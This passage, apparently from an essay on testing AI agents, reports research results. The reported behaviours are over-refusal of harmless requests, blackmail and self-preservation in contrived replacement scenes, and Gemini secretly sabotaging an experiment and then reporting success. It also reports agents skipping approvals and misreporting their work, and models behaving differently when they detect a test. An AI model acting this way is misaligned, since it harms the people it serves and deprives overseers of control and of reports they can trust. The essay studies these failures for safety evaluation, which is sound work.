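Training on impossible inputs fully protected one kind of classifier and did nothing for another, and the researchers could explain the difference only after they had realistic examples to compare. This is a reason not to assume that an agent's failures in impossible situations predict its failures in possible ones, or that they don't. A team in the refund shop's position would also need some realistic failures before it could judge whether the impossible ones resemble them.

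### Internal states that no input has to produce

Latent adversarial training goes further from real situations than any search over configurations. A language model turns its input into activations, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. The training changes these activations directly, so there may be no input that would produce the changed values.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed the method for failures that developers have not identified. They used it to remove trojans, hidden triggers that somebody has planted in a model, and to defend against kinds of attack that the training had left out. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, then aimed the method at chosen behaviours. Write f for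 the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations, and g for the part that turns activations into a reply. Each round has two steps:

1. Find a change δ, no larger than a cap ε, that makes the harmful reply as likely as possible when the model continues from f(x) + δ.
2. Adjust the model so that it gives the harmless reply from f(x) + δ anyway.

The cap is a distance bound on the model's internal state. Sheshadri and colleagues change four layers at once, and only at the positions of the prompt, so the model still has to write its own reply. They combined the method with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and with similar changes to the numbers that represent the input words. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the share of attacks that drew a harmful reply was:

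| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With internal changes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request asked directly | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Program adds an optimised string (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

All four attacks use text that somebody could send, so training on internal states that no known input produces reduced failures that can occur. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The Llama 3 results include no model trained with only the internal changes or only the changes to the input numbers, so the two effects can't be separated. Sheshadri and colleagues also found by hand that in some cases most of the "successful" attacks may be grading errors, so the true success rates may be lower throughout. They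 could still break the final model with prompts they wrote themselves.

The method also helps when testers cannot guess the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary adversarial training strengthened a planted trigger, a sign in the prompt that the year was 2024. Their own training made trigger removal more effective even when they did not know the trigger and had only a vague description of the bad behaviour.

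Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, used no harmful requests in training. They trained models to answer "I do not agree with this statement" to 66 statements from public personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", while internal changes pushed the models to agree. Thirty rounds took minutes on one graphics processor. Qwen3-8B, an open model, then complied with almost none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, whether they were made directly or through one of five jailbreak methods. Standard latent adversarial training used 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones.

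Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a model's representations of personality and of harm avoidance share structure, which would be the kind of common cause that supporters of wide searches expect. Their other experiments make this less certain. When they paired the statements with random answers, or with the opposite of the right answers, harmful compliance also fell eventually, but general ability fell sharply too. Part of the effect may therefore be damage, since a model that has lost its skills cannot write a useful harmful reply. With the right answers, Qwen3-8B kept its ability, so damage is unlikely to explain the main result. Merzouk and colleagues propose comparing the internal direction that their training teaches with the direction of ordinary refusals, much as Dyrmishi and colleagues compared attacks, but have not done so.

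The personality training made models more cautious. Qwen3-8B refused 53% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful before training, 66% after the personality training, and 99% after standard latent adversarial training that gave similar resistance to attack. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not design an attack against the personality training.

This is the best evidence for learning from states that could never occur, but it concerns one kind of failure. In every round, the trainer picks the internal change that produces a behaviour developers already want to prevent. A search that maximises f over order records isn't restricted to such behaviours and returns whatever makes the agent fail.

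### Learning the wrong odds

Training on chosen situations can also give an agent a false idea of how often things happen. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied programs that choose training environments where an agent has most to learn. Many of these programs maximise regret, the gap between the best possible result and the agent's own. An advantage of using regret is that it excludes unsolvable environments, where the gap is zero because nobody can succeed.

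The problem arises when the environment contains a fact that the agent cannot see. In one test, an agent finds its way through up to eight rooms and must then eat an apple or a banana. A hidden setting decides which is correct. The reward is 3 for a correct apple, 10 for a correct banana, and 0 for a wrong choice. In deployment, the apple is correct 70% of the time. Always choosing the apple therefore gives an average reward of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and always choosing the banana gives 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, so the agent should choose the banana.

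An agent that always chooses the banana has a regret of 3 when the apple is correct and 0 when the banana is, so the program selects apple levels. Once the apple is correct in more than 77% of training levels, choosing it earns more reward in training and the agent switches. Its regret is then 10 on banana levels, so the program selects banana levels again. In the experiment, the correct fruit alternated rapidly, and the resulting agents did worse than agents trained on randomly drawn levels.

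The simple correction is to let the program choose the rooms but draw the fruit at its real rate. Agents trained this way settled on the banana and solved longer mazes than the other agents did. But this stops the program from selecting rare hidden facts for practice, so Jiang and colleagues developed a second correction, SAMPLR. The program can still choose any environment. At each step, a copy of the simulator starts from the agent's exact situation, redraws the hidden facts at their real odds given what the agent has observed so far, and carries out the agent's action. The agent learns from the result in the copy.

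They tested it on a simulated racing car and patches of invisible ice with no grip at all. Each track had its own share of ice, about 6% on average. Scores rise with the distance and speed driven:

| Test tracks | Random training tracks | Uncorrected selection | Ice drawn at real odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic mix of ice | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% ice | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
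| 40% ice | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |

Under the assumed odds, about one track in 2,000 has at least 40% ice. SAMPLR's drivers coped much better with such tracks and did no worse on the realistic mix, so practising on very improbable situations helped once the odds were corrected. Uncorrected selection showed drivers less ice than random selection did, probably because dry tracks offer higher scores and so more room for regret. Jiang and colleagues had warned of the opposite, that it might make drivers too cautious by showing them too much ice. A tester can expect some bias from such a search, but its direction is hard to predict.

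When the refund tool times out, the refund agent can't tell whether the first payment went through. Suppose a second payment costs the shop 40 euros and handing the case to an employee costs 5. If the first payment went through in 10% of timeouts, trying again costs 4 euros on average. A failure search collects the cases where trying again paid the customer twice. If these make up half of the training timeouts, trying again costs 20 euros on average in training, and the agent learns to hand over every time. This costs the shop one euro more per timeout than trying again. With the correction, the shop would train on the same timeouts but randomly redraw whether the first payment went through, with a 10% chance that it did.

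Jiang and colleagues show that false frequencies in training change the best decision only if the agent cannot infer the hidden fact from its observations. A reply dated 32 February is visibly wrong, so meeting it often in training should not distort the agent's estimate of anything else. An order under a nonexistent customer number is harder to spot. An agent trained on many such orders may learn that ordinary-looking orders often belong to nobody, and refuse refunds that are due. The correction would never redraw the customer as nonexistent, because the real probability of that is zero, so the agent would learn nothing about ownership from the impossible order.

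The correction needs the real odds of each hidden fact and a simulator that can return to an exact state. A test copy of the shop's software could serve as the simulator. Finding the odds again requires estimating rare events from logs, but only for facts the agent cannot see.

### Tool-using agents

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have hardened a tool-using agent on impossible configurations and then measured it on possible ones. The nearest results come from AgentRobustBench, in which Zhou and colleagues compared two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one trained on clean tasks and the other on altered tasks that included no failed tool calls. In tests where a tool call failed, the copy trained on clean tasks failed 808 times, giving up without a second call in 380 cases and making a wrong second call in 428. The copy trained on altered tasks failed 702 times, giving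 up in about 240 cases and making a wrong call in about 462.

Retrying more often helps when a correct second call counts as a success, but in the refund shop the extra wrong calls could send money to the wrong person.

Another of their experiments measured how much training on some kinds of fault helps with others. The model trained on clean tasks chose correctly in 18.8% of tests with misleading tool details. Training on other alterations raised this to 23.0%, and the same amount of training with misleading details included raised it to 30.3%. Training on other faults therefore gave a bit more than a third of the gain from training that included misleading details. Every fault in both experiments resembles something that developers or researchers have reported, so the experiments measured transfer between possible faults. The Go program KataGo had to learn each form of the ring attack separately,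 which suggests that even this transfer can be weak.

The shop could run the missing experiment on a small scale. It would train one copy of its agent on records that break the schema and another on an equal number of requests with shared names. It would then test both copies, and one without this training, on new requests with shared names and on ordinary refunds. The ordinary refunds matter because an agent that had learned never to issue refunds would pass every test with shared names.

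## Whether an artificial scene changes how the agent behaves

A language model can sometimes tell that a researcher built its input, which the botnet and malware detectors in the hardening experiments could not do. If the refund agent concludes that a tester wrote the customer's message, it may handle the request differently from a real one, which would make the test a poor guide to its behaviour in the shop. This is the second point on which the two views disagree. It has little to do with impossible situations, because a possible scene can still look staged.

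### How a model recognises a test

*A framework for eval awareness* defines evaluation awareness as a language model's inference, from cues, that it is being evaluated. In evaluation gaming, the model also acts strategically to get a better outcome from the test. A model can notice a test and behave as usual, in which case the result is still valid. It can also change its behaviour without any strategy, as people often do when someone watches them.

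Testers cannot directly observe whether an agent is aware that a scene is artificial. Counting how often agents voice suspicion probably understates this awareness, and asking a model to compare transcripts, as the realism win rate does, probably overstates it.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model because the model voiced suspicion so often that the evaluator no longer trusted its own tests.

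As Anthropic noted when it revised Petri's scenarios, some cues that a scene is artificial come from the surroundings of a task and others from the task itself. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the refund agent pays refunds that customers aren't owed when it believes nobody will check. The tester can copy the order, the names and the tool replies from real logs. But the scene also needs a note saying that the shop never reviews refunds under 50 euros, and a customer who asks for 49 euros without proof of purchase. That coincidence looks suspicious, but the test depends on it.

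*It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* shows that these cues can be hard to remove. The experiment used scenes from a benchmark by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. In a typical scene, an agent has one goal from its operator, then reads in a memo that management wants something else, and finds that it could switch off the program that monitors it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, put the probability that each scene was a test at 0.90 to 0.98, compared with mostly 0.1 to 0.35 for real prompts.

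A model then rewrote each scene to remove whatever the judge had objected to, while keeping the conflict between the two goals. After three to five rounds, the scenes barely worked as tests, and the judge's estimates had not moved. Combining longer documents, a second change of goal, softer dilemmas and deliberate typos lowered the estimates only to between 0.80 and 0.90. The judge's reasons explain why. The sorting in the last column is approximate.

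| What the judge objected to | Share of judgements | Source of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that directly contradict each other | 97% | Task |
| Threats to the AI if it disobeys | 89% | Task |
| Monitoring tools and suspicious technical details | 83% | Both |
| Company documents that an AI would not normally see | 74% | Surroundings |
| A scene with every element a test would need | 31% | Surroundings |

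The judge stopped classifying the scenes as tests when the rewriting model was allowed to drop the conflict. So the conflict was the main cue, and better staging could not hide it.

The experiment probably overstates the difficulty, because users almost never ask a model whether it is in a test, so the question is a hint. A reader who had run similar experiments reported that Claude models tend to jump between high and low estimates, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.83 may be more progress than it looks. All the judgements came from a single model that is now several generations old, though newer models are unlikely to be easier to fool.

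### The blackmail scene

The best-known dispute about contrived tests concerns experiments that Aengus Lynch and others published with Anthropic in June 2025. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* describes the main scene, in which a language model handles email for a fictional company called Summit Bridge. It reads emails showing that an executive, Kyle, is having an affair and will soon replace it with another system. In some versions, the model is also instructed to serve American interests, a goal its replacement would not share.

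Lynch's team tested 16 models. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, while GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 80%. In a second scene, Kyle was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models in that comparison cancelled it in more than half of their runs. The team had left out any model that cancelled more than 1% of alerts when the scene gave it no reason to let Kyle die, so the models probably didn't cancel because they misunderstood the tool.

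Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic called the second scene "extremely contrived" and even less probable than the first. The blackmail scene was also artificial. In posts reproduced in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch says that the team went through hundreds of prompts, adding details such as an unreachable chief executive and an imminent deadline until harm seemed to be the model's only option. The published report also acknowledged that its prompts put many important facts side by side. This may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model uses the affair because the story mentions it.

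The team closed off the other options to find out whether a model would choose harm over failure. According to the report, models generally preferred ethical means when these were available, and Anthropic knew of no case in real use where a model had made the harmful choice. Lynch also points out that prompts tuned on one Claude model worked unchanged on models from other companies, so a quirk of one model's training is an unlikely cause.

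Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the work as an existence proof. Developers train models not to blackmail people, and he argues that the training has failed if a model does it anywhere, even in a scene it takes for fiction. He sees the project as one step in narrowing the gap between very artificial scenes that produce misconduct and very realistic ones that don't. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* similarly treats such tests as a way to learn which situations lead to which actions. It suggests measuring how long people take to elicit a behaviour, much as the Go researchers measured the computation behind an attack.

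The blogger Nostalgebraist sharply criticized the blackmail scene, mainly for its missing link to real use. Nostalgebraist argued that a tester should be able to describe a real situation, show that it would produce roughly the same inputs as the test, and explain what harm the model's reply would then do. The blackmail scene was so odd, in Nostalgebraist's view, that nobody could say what real situation it represented.

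Nostalgebraist then wrote more ordinary versions, in which a company was moving one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a competitor's model and the employees behaved professionally. Opus 4 blackmailed somebody in 1 of 30 runs, but it accepted the change in only about half. In many others it leaked the affair to colleagues or invented technical reasons against the switch. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original results, because a real company could easily send such emails to a model.

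Much of the model's self-preserving behavior depended on one sentence in its instructions, which told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals. Without that sentence, the model made no attempt at self-preservation in any of the ten runs of one version. Lynch reports that the model still resorted to blackmail in the original scene when the sentence was removed.

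These small experiments partly support both sides. The contrived scene greatly overstated how often Opus 4 would resort to blackmail, but it showed a tendency that also appeared in a more believable scene. A tester who had only the contrived scene could not have known either of these things. The sentence about goals is plausible, because many developers urge an agent in its instructions to pursue its objectives.

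Lynch's team also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the scene was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the scene was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. Opus 4 usually did not play along when it thought the scene was a test, though critics of contrived tests might have expected it to. The combined rate for the two groups was therefore at most 55%, far below the 96% in the main experiment. If the scenes were otherwise alike, asking the model to decide whether the scene was real made blackmail less common.

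### Four ways to read the same scene

The Opus 4 result suggests a simple rule, that a model which spots a test behaves better. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how language models reach their outputs, found that Gemini often broke this rule. The team ran Gemini on three public sets of tests:

| Test suite | Scene | Unethical option | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODCV-Bench | 40 work tasks, each in two versions | For example, inventing patient data to pass an audit | 400 |
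| Secret Number | Guess a number from 1 to 1,024 in 15 tries | Open the file that holds the answer, or switch off the noise | 60 |
| Agentic Misalignment | A variant of the blackmail scene | Blackmail the executive | 100 |

In Secret Number, the model gets a hint after each guess about whether the answer is higher or lower, but 30% of these hints are false. Each hint supplies at most about 0.12 bits of information, and 15 hints supply less than 2 of the 10 bits needed to pick out one number, so an honest player will usually fail. The instructions forbid cheating, and one version explicitly allows giving up. Gemini still cheated often in that version, though somewhat less.

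One language model judged whether each run was ethical. A second read Gemini's full reasoning and scored, from 0 to 5, how clearly Gemini treated the scene as something other than what it was presented as. A score of 2 or more counted as clear awareness, and the team adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores agreed with the team's own reading of such runs. The second judge scored only Gemini because the team could not see the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Those two models served as reference points and generally behaved as the tests intended.

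Gemini's rate of unethical actions was hardly lower in the runs with clear awareness than in all its runs. The average concealed large differences, which depended on what Gemini took the scene to be:

| Gemini's reading of the scene | Unethical actions, compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap, such as bait or an attempt to break its rules | Fewer |
| A test of safety or ethics | Fewer |
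| A puzzle or a test of skill | More |
| A simulation or role-play without real consequences | More |

In its reasoning during one run of the blackmail scene, Gemini listed the affair, the deadline and the chief executive's long flight, called them a "classic puzzle setup", and concluded that blackmail was the solution. This is the Chekhov's gun effect that Lynch's team had worried about. Other runs were harder to classify. In an ODCV-Bench task, Gemini identified an ethics test, considered whether there was a trap, and then manipulated the data anyway because it found the puzzle so clever.

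If these scenes were games, the actions would be much easier to excuse, just as nobody blames an actor for a murder on stage. DeepMind's team does not think this excuses the model. An agent that readily treats a scene as a puzzle to solve may do the same in deployment, when a real situation resembles one. For example, a shop might well give its refund agent a strict target, an awkward rule and an obvious way around the rule.

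### Why the test may not give a bound in either direction

DeepMind's team concludes that contrived tests often do not give even a one-sided bound on how often an agent misbehaves in use, because awareness of being tested can make Gemini behave better or worse. If awareness only ever made models behave better, an agent that misbehaved in 10% of test runs would misbehave at least that often in use.

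Suppose the refund agent, faced with a certain temptation, pays out money improperly in 10% of real cases. Suppose also that it does so in 2% of the scenes it takes for a safety test or a trap, and in 40% of those it takes for a puzzle or a game. Two teams of testers build scenes around the same temptation:

| How the agent reads the scene | First team's runs | Second team's runs | Improper payments |
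|---|---|---|---|
| As real | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| As a safety test or a trap | 30% | 60% | 2% |
| As a puzzle or a game | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall rate in the test | 16.6% | 8.2% | |

These invented figures show how the first team could overstate the danger and the second understate it with the same agent. Neither team can correct its result without knowing how the agent interpreted each scene, which the agent does not always write down. DeepMind's team found many runs with only faint signs of role-play, which it could not distinguish from ordinary reasoning about how to answer the prompt.

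The same problem weakens the bounding argument for unconstrained searches, which holds only if the search can build every real situation. If every scene a tester builds contains some sign that it is a test, the search does not include the real situations. An agent that behaved well only when it noticed such signs could pass the widest search and still fail in use.

### Association and cause

DeepMind's team says its results show an association and provide no direct evidence of cause. Gemini might misbehave because it sees the scene as a puzzle, or some scenes might both look like puzzles and make misconduct tempting. Gemini might also decide what to do first and then describe the scene to fit. The team thinks the model is unlikely to write "this is a puzzle" as an excuse, because these tests judge it by its actions, so it would fail anyway.

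*Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to establishing a cause, though with simpler tasks. The researchers gave 17 models forbidden requests that used a known role-play trick, and began each model's reasoning with a statement that this was an evaluation. The share of safe replies rose by 33 percentage points on average. It rose from 9% to 98% for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, but hardly changed for three small models.

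Here the researchers controlled whether the model appeared to have written that it was under evaluation, so differences between scenes cannot explain the rise. But the model may also take that text as a hint about which answer the evaluator wants. The result covers only refusals of harmful requests, where the right answer in a test is obvious, so the text might have a different effect in a scene that looks like a puzzle.

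Other researchers steer a model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its internal activations while it runs. DeepMind's team cites evidence from Anthropic's reports that Claude misbehaves more often when steered away from talking about evaluation. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) explains why this result is hard to interpret. The pattern for awareness may overlap with the pattern for refusal, so subtracting the first may directly weaken the second. The model would then misbehave more even if its beliefs about the test did not affect its actions.

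DeepMind's team considers steering worth trying when a model behaves perfectly in a test, because any misconduct it uncovers should be reported even if steering caused some of it. But if a model misbehaves and says it is solving a puzzle, the team would treat better behaviour after steering as weak evidence that the model is safe.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) tests another explanation, that models misbehave in scenes about scheming AI partly because they detect that the researchers expect it. Steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features linked to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features linked to scheming. Models with extra training in sycophancy also seemed better at detecting signs of a test. These findings fit one blackmail run in which Gemini remarked that the goal of such scenarios is for the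 AI to show self-preservation. But the paper's evidence concerns awareness more than misconduct, and the steering results come from one fairly small model.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* reports a second round of case studies, in which Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) could compare runs of one scene where the agent voiced suspicion that it was artificial with runs where the agent did not. The agent works on a research project at an AI company, and its superiors have overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own states. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data file with zeros and reported that the experiment had run successfully.

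Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them in secret. Only one of the other eleven models interfered secretly, and it did so in a single run. Gemini also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is as close to equal rates as 11 cases allow.

In this scene, there is no sign that voicing suspicion changed Gemini's behaviour, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Gemini might also have recognised the test in runs where it did not say so. Lynch and colleagues also say that they searched for the scene partly by trying versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its high rate partly reflects how the search worked.

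### One sentence in a spreadsheet, and bait in real code

DeepMind has tested Gemini with two designs that make opposite compromises. The broader one, *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), builds on the auditing tool Petri and looks for sabotage by agents that write code or do research. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of runs across 17 simulated workplaces, each with some incentive for sabotage. The rate rose to as much as 8% with an auditor that tried to provoke misconduct. Lindner and colleagues attribute many of the cases to overeagerness, meaning the models became too absorbed in a role or pursued a goal too hard.

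Gram also includes a program that investigates a failure by changing one thing at a time. In one scene, the agent summarises a budget spreadsheet that recommends replacing the agent. Removing a single sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the rate of sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Removing phrases that called the agent a powerful AI and placed it in a "sandboxed environment" lowered the rate further. More realistic scenes with fewer nudges generally brought sabotage close to zero.

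The large drop may have occurred because the sentence gave the agent a motive, so removing it removed the thing being tested. Or the sentence may have made the scene seem fictional to the agent, since a spreadsheet that mentions wiping an AI's weights reads more like fiction than accounting. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the same sentence could have had both effects. A tester could try to separate them by keeping the replacement in the scenario but describing it in ordinary business terms, as Nostalgebraist did.

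Whichever explanation is right, supporters of wide searches would call such sensitivity to one sentence a fault. Realistic tests would rarely reveal it, because at a rate of 0.2%, a tester needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

DeepMind's second design uses honeypots, which in computer security are systems set up as bait. The agent gets an ordinary coding task in one of the company's real internal codebases for alignment research. The task itself gives the agent a chance to misbehave, and the researchers plant no flaws. In one example, the agent reviews a series of changes that includes an upgrade to the model that watches other models for signs of scheming. An agent with bad aims could find an excuse to undo the upgrade, which an honest agent has no reason to do.

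| | Gram | Honeypots in real code |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the scene | A language model, from a short description | Researchers, inside code the company uses |
| Range of situations | Wide, and quick to extend | Narrow, because each task takes work |
| Meaning of a failure | Possibly role-play or a reaction to a phrase | Strong evidence of bad aims, if no prompt suggested them |
| Meaning of a clean result | The agent resisted many staged temptations | The agent resisted a few realistic ones |

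DeepMind ran the honeypots on three Gemini models. In some conditions it added instructions that gave the model a hidden goal, such as legal personhood for AI, to see how a misaligned model would act. DeepMind concluded that current Gemini models do not appear to be coherently misaligned, though prompts can lead them to scheme in sophisticated ways.

The honeypots probably contain fewer cues from the surroundings than any simulated scene. But DeepMind did not show models a honeypot and a real session side by side and ask which was which. Its researchers expect that such a comparison would reveal more awareness of being tested than the models voice. Outsiders lack the company's code, so they can hardly repeat the tests.

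Even if an agent believes a test scene is real, its behavior there may not show how it will behave in deployment. *A framework for eval awareness* gives the example of a model that passes a convincing test in which it secures a company's network alone. The company then puts it in a team, and it reacts badly to working with others. Using real code in a scene guarantees only that the scene resembles the work the code came from.

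### More realism or more attempts

Most testers have a fixed budget, so they must also choose between making scenes more believable and running more of them. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues compared the two uses in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. In one version of their audits, the auditor model refined each move through the rounds of criticism and revision described earlier. In the other, it wrote each move once but got 235 turns instead of 30, at a similar total cost. It typically spread those turns over eight or nine separate attempts, or branches.

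After the extra turns, the most concerning branch scored higher for misconduct than the refined audit for all three models in the comparison. These branches were also far less realistic. Refined audits of Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 28% of their comparisons with real transcripts, about ten percentage points more than the most realistic branches. The selected branches were three to five times as long as ordinary audits, which may have made them easier to recognise as artificial.

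Part of the difference in misconduct comes from choosing the worst of several branches. If each branch independently had a 10% chance of serious misconduct, at least one of nine would include it 61% of the time. The worst branch is therefore good evidence that a failure exists but weak evidence of how common it is.

Refinement also changed which failures appeared, because the audits became less blunt and built up more gradually. Average misconduct scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it had found evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never combined those three conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead.

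Sonnet 4.6 refused a harmful request when an ordinary audit made it openly, but it went along with similar harm inside routine work, often after noting the problem in its own reasoning. During long tasks, Opus 4.8 sometimes skipped required approvals or reported steps it had not carried out. The ordinary audits were shorter and gave it less opportunity to do either. A team that ran only blunt scenes would have missed these failures, which a company could plausibly encounter in use.

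The same researchers tried making only the surroundings realistic by running the model under test inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, which gave it genuine instructions and tool descriptions. On coding scenes, the realism win rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 9% to 21%. For the four other models, it rose from between 0.1% and 2% to 2 or 3%. The auditor still wrote the user's messages and the tools' replies, which may account for some of the remaining cues. But the small gains also fit the earlier finding that a scene's central conflict reveals that it is artificial, whatever the surroundings.

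Ahlqvist and colleagues prefer extra turns when the aim is to provoke as much misconduct as possible, because current models rarely appear to game their tests. They prefer refinement when testers worry about gaming and need some confidence that a clean result reflects the model's real behaviour. It is hard to know which case applies, because a model that gamed its tests well would also show few signs of doing so. A tester who chose extra turns because such signs were rare would find plenty of failures, but only in scenes the model didn't recognise as tests.

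## What a plausibility limit leaves out

A tester who limits a search to believable situations accepts missing some real failures. The two views also disagree about how much harm those failures do. The harm depends partly on scale, because even a very rare failure can happen many times when an agent serves millions of customers.

### Ten million refunds a year

Suppose the refund agent handles ten million requests a year. Multiplying that number by p × f gives about 16,000 failures from shared names, 10,000 from timeouts, one from the 31 February reply and none from the broken records. A limit that hides the 31 February reply therefore hides one failure in about 26,000, which the shop could reasonably ignore.

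But the probability of that reply is also the figure the shop knows least about. If the estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, the reply arrives 1,000 times a year and causes 950 failures. The shop's estimate for timeouts can't be that far off, because they occur in 2% of requests and appear in the logs every day. Errors this large are possible only for rare events, which a plausibility limit tends to exclude.

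Longer logs reduce the uncertainty slowly. If an event never appears in n independent requests, a tester can be about 95% confident that its probability is below 3/n. For a log of 50,000 requests without the reply, that upper bound is 0.00006, which still allows 600 such replies and 570 failures a year. Showing that the reply is as rare as one in ten million would require 30 million requests without it, or three years of the shop's traffic. A shop with 10,000 requests a year could tolerate the same error, because it would see the reply once in a thousand years on the low estimate and once a year on the high one.

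A cutoff on the probability of each configuration also does little to limit their combined probability. Suppose the limit excludes configurations rarer than one in a million, and the refund tool has 5,000 different odd replies, each as rare and as harmful as the 31 February one. Each causes about one failure a year, and together they cause 4,750. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, similarly expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent once a model is in wide use.

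The product p × f also treats all failures as equally costly. If each mistake over a shared name costs 40 euros, such mistakes cost the shop 640,000 euros a year. The 31 February reply would cost the shop as much only if each failure cost about 670,000 euros. A single wrong refund could not cost that much, but a fault that made the agent pay a whole day's refunds twice would cost about 1.1 million.

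### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman entered a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco against a red light and paused in a traffic lane. A Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. These details come from a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator.

The taxi braked hard and steered right, but it ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that it travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so it moved the car out of the traffic lane when it should have kept it still.

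The scene contains two events, the collision and the dragging, and only the dragging is clearly a software failure. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation, covers five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians. In each one, the car took avoiding action but could not avoid the collision. The dragging was avoidable, since Cruise reported that its updated software would have kept the car still. A search that discards scenes with an unavoidable collision, as STRIVE does, might therefore have discarded this one, including the fault in the pullover.

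A prior fitted to ordinary driving would almost certainly have excluded the scene. The recordings used in STRIVE contained no collisions, so a model trained on them has no examples of a person thrown across a lane. Suppose a tester models pedestrians' accelerations with a bell curve that has a spread of 1 metre per second squared, and that the Nissan's impact produced an acceleration of 50. The penalty for that one movement would be about 1,250, compared with about 6.4 for the refund agent's whole path through a shared name. Adaptive stress testing would return the scene only if it found no more likely failure.

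A distance bound would probably have excluded this case too. Starting from an ordinary recorded crossing, the search would have to move the pedestrian into another lane almost at once and leave her on the ground. A cap that allowed this would also allow many impossible movements. A tester might instead reasonably forbid any movement that a pedestrian's legs cannot produce, but that rule would exclude a pedestrian thrown by a Nissan.

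A human rater would probably have accepted the scene, because a car could plausibly knock someone into the next lane. But a rater judges only what the search proposes. If the search limits the other cars to normal human driving, it never proposes a scene in which a car hits a pedestrian and leaves.

How rare the scene was depends on how broadly we describe it. The exact sequence may never happen again, but the recall covers collisions with any pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this software every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles by then. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 5% to 39%, and a fleet that drove a billion miles a year would have 10 to 100 of them.

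A test could have exposed the fault by placing a person on the ground in front of the car, with no account of how she got there. The case is good evidence for searching beyond recorded traffic, but not for studying impossible situations, because the scene was possible.

Real accidents can correct a limit that was too narrow, but only if companies report them fully. The California DMV suspended Cruise's permit partly because it learned of the pullover from another agency. The law firm found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video for regulators, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. It also found that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging.

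### Test under harsher conditions, then correct the count

A middle position, called importance sampling, is to let the search visit unlikely situations often and then reduce the weight of each failure it finds there. The tester draws configurations from a harsher distribution q instead of the real one, p, and counts each failure as p/q failures. If a configuration is a hundred times less common in the real world than in the test, a failure in it counts as one hundredth of a failure.

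Suppose the shop runs 1,000 tests, divided as follows. The failure counts are the ones to expect from the rates in the earlier example.

| Configuration | Share in use | Tests | Weight of a failure | Failures | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.976 | 200 | 4.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Timeout | 0.02 | 300 | 0.0667 | 15 | 1.0 |
| Shared name | 0.004 | 300 | 0.0133 | 120 | 1.6 |
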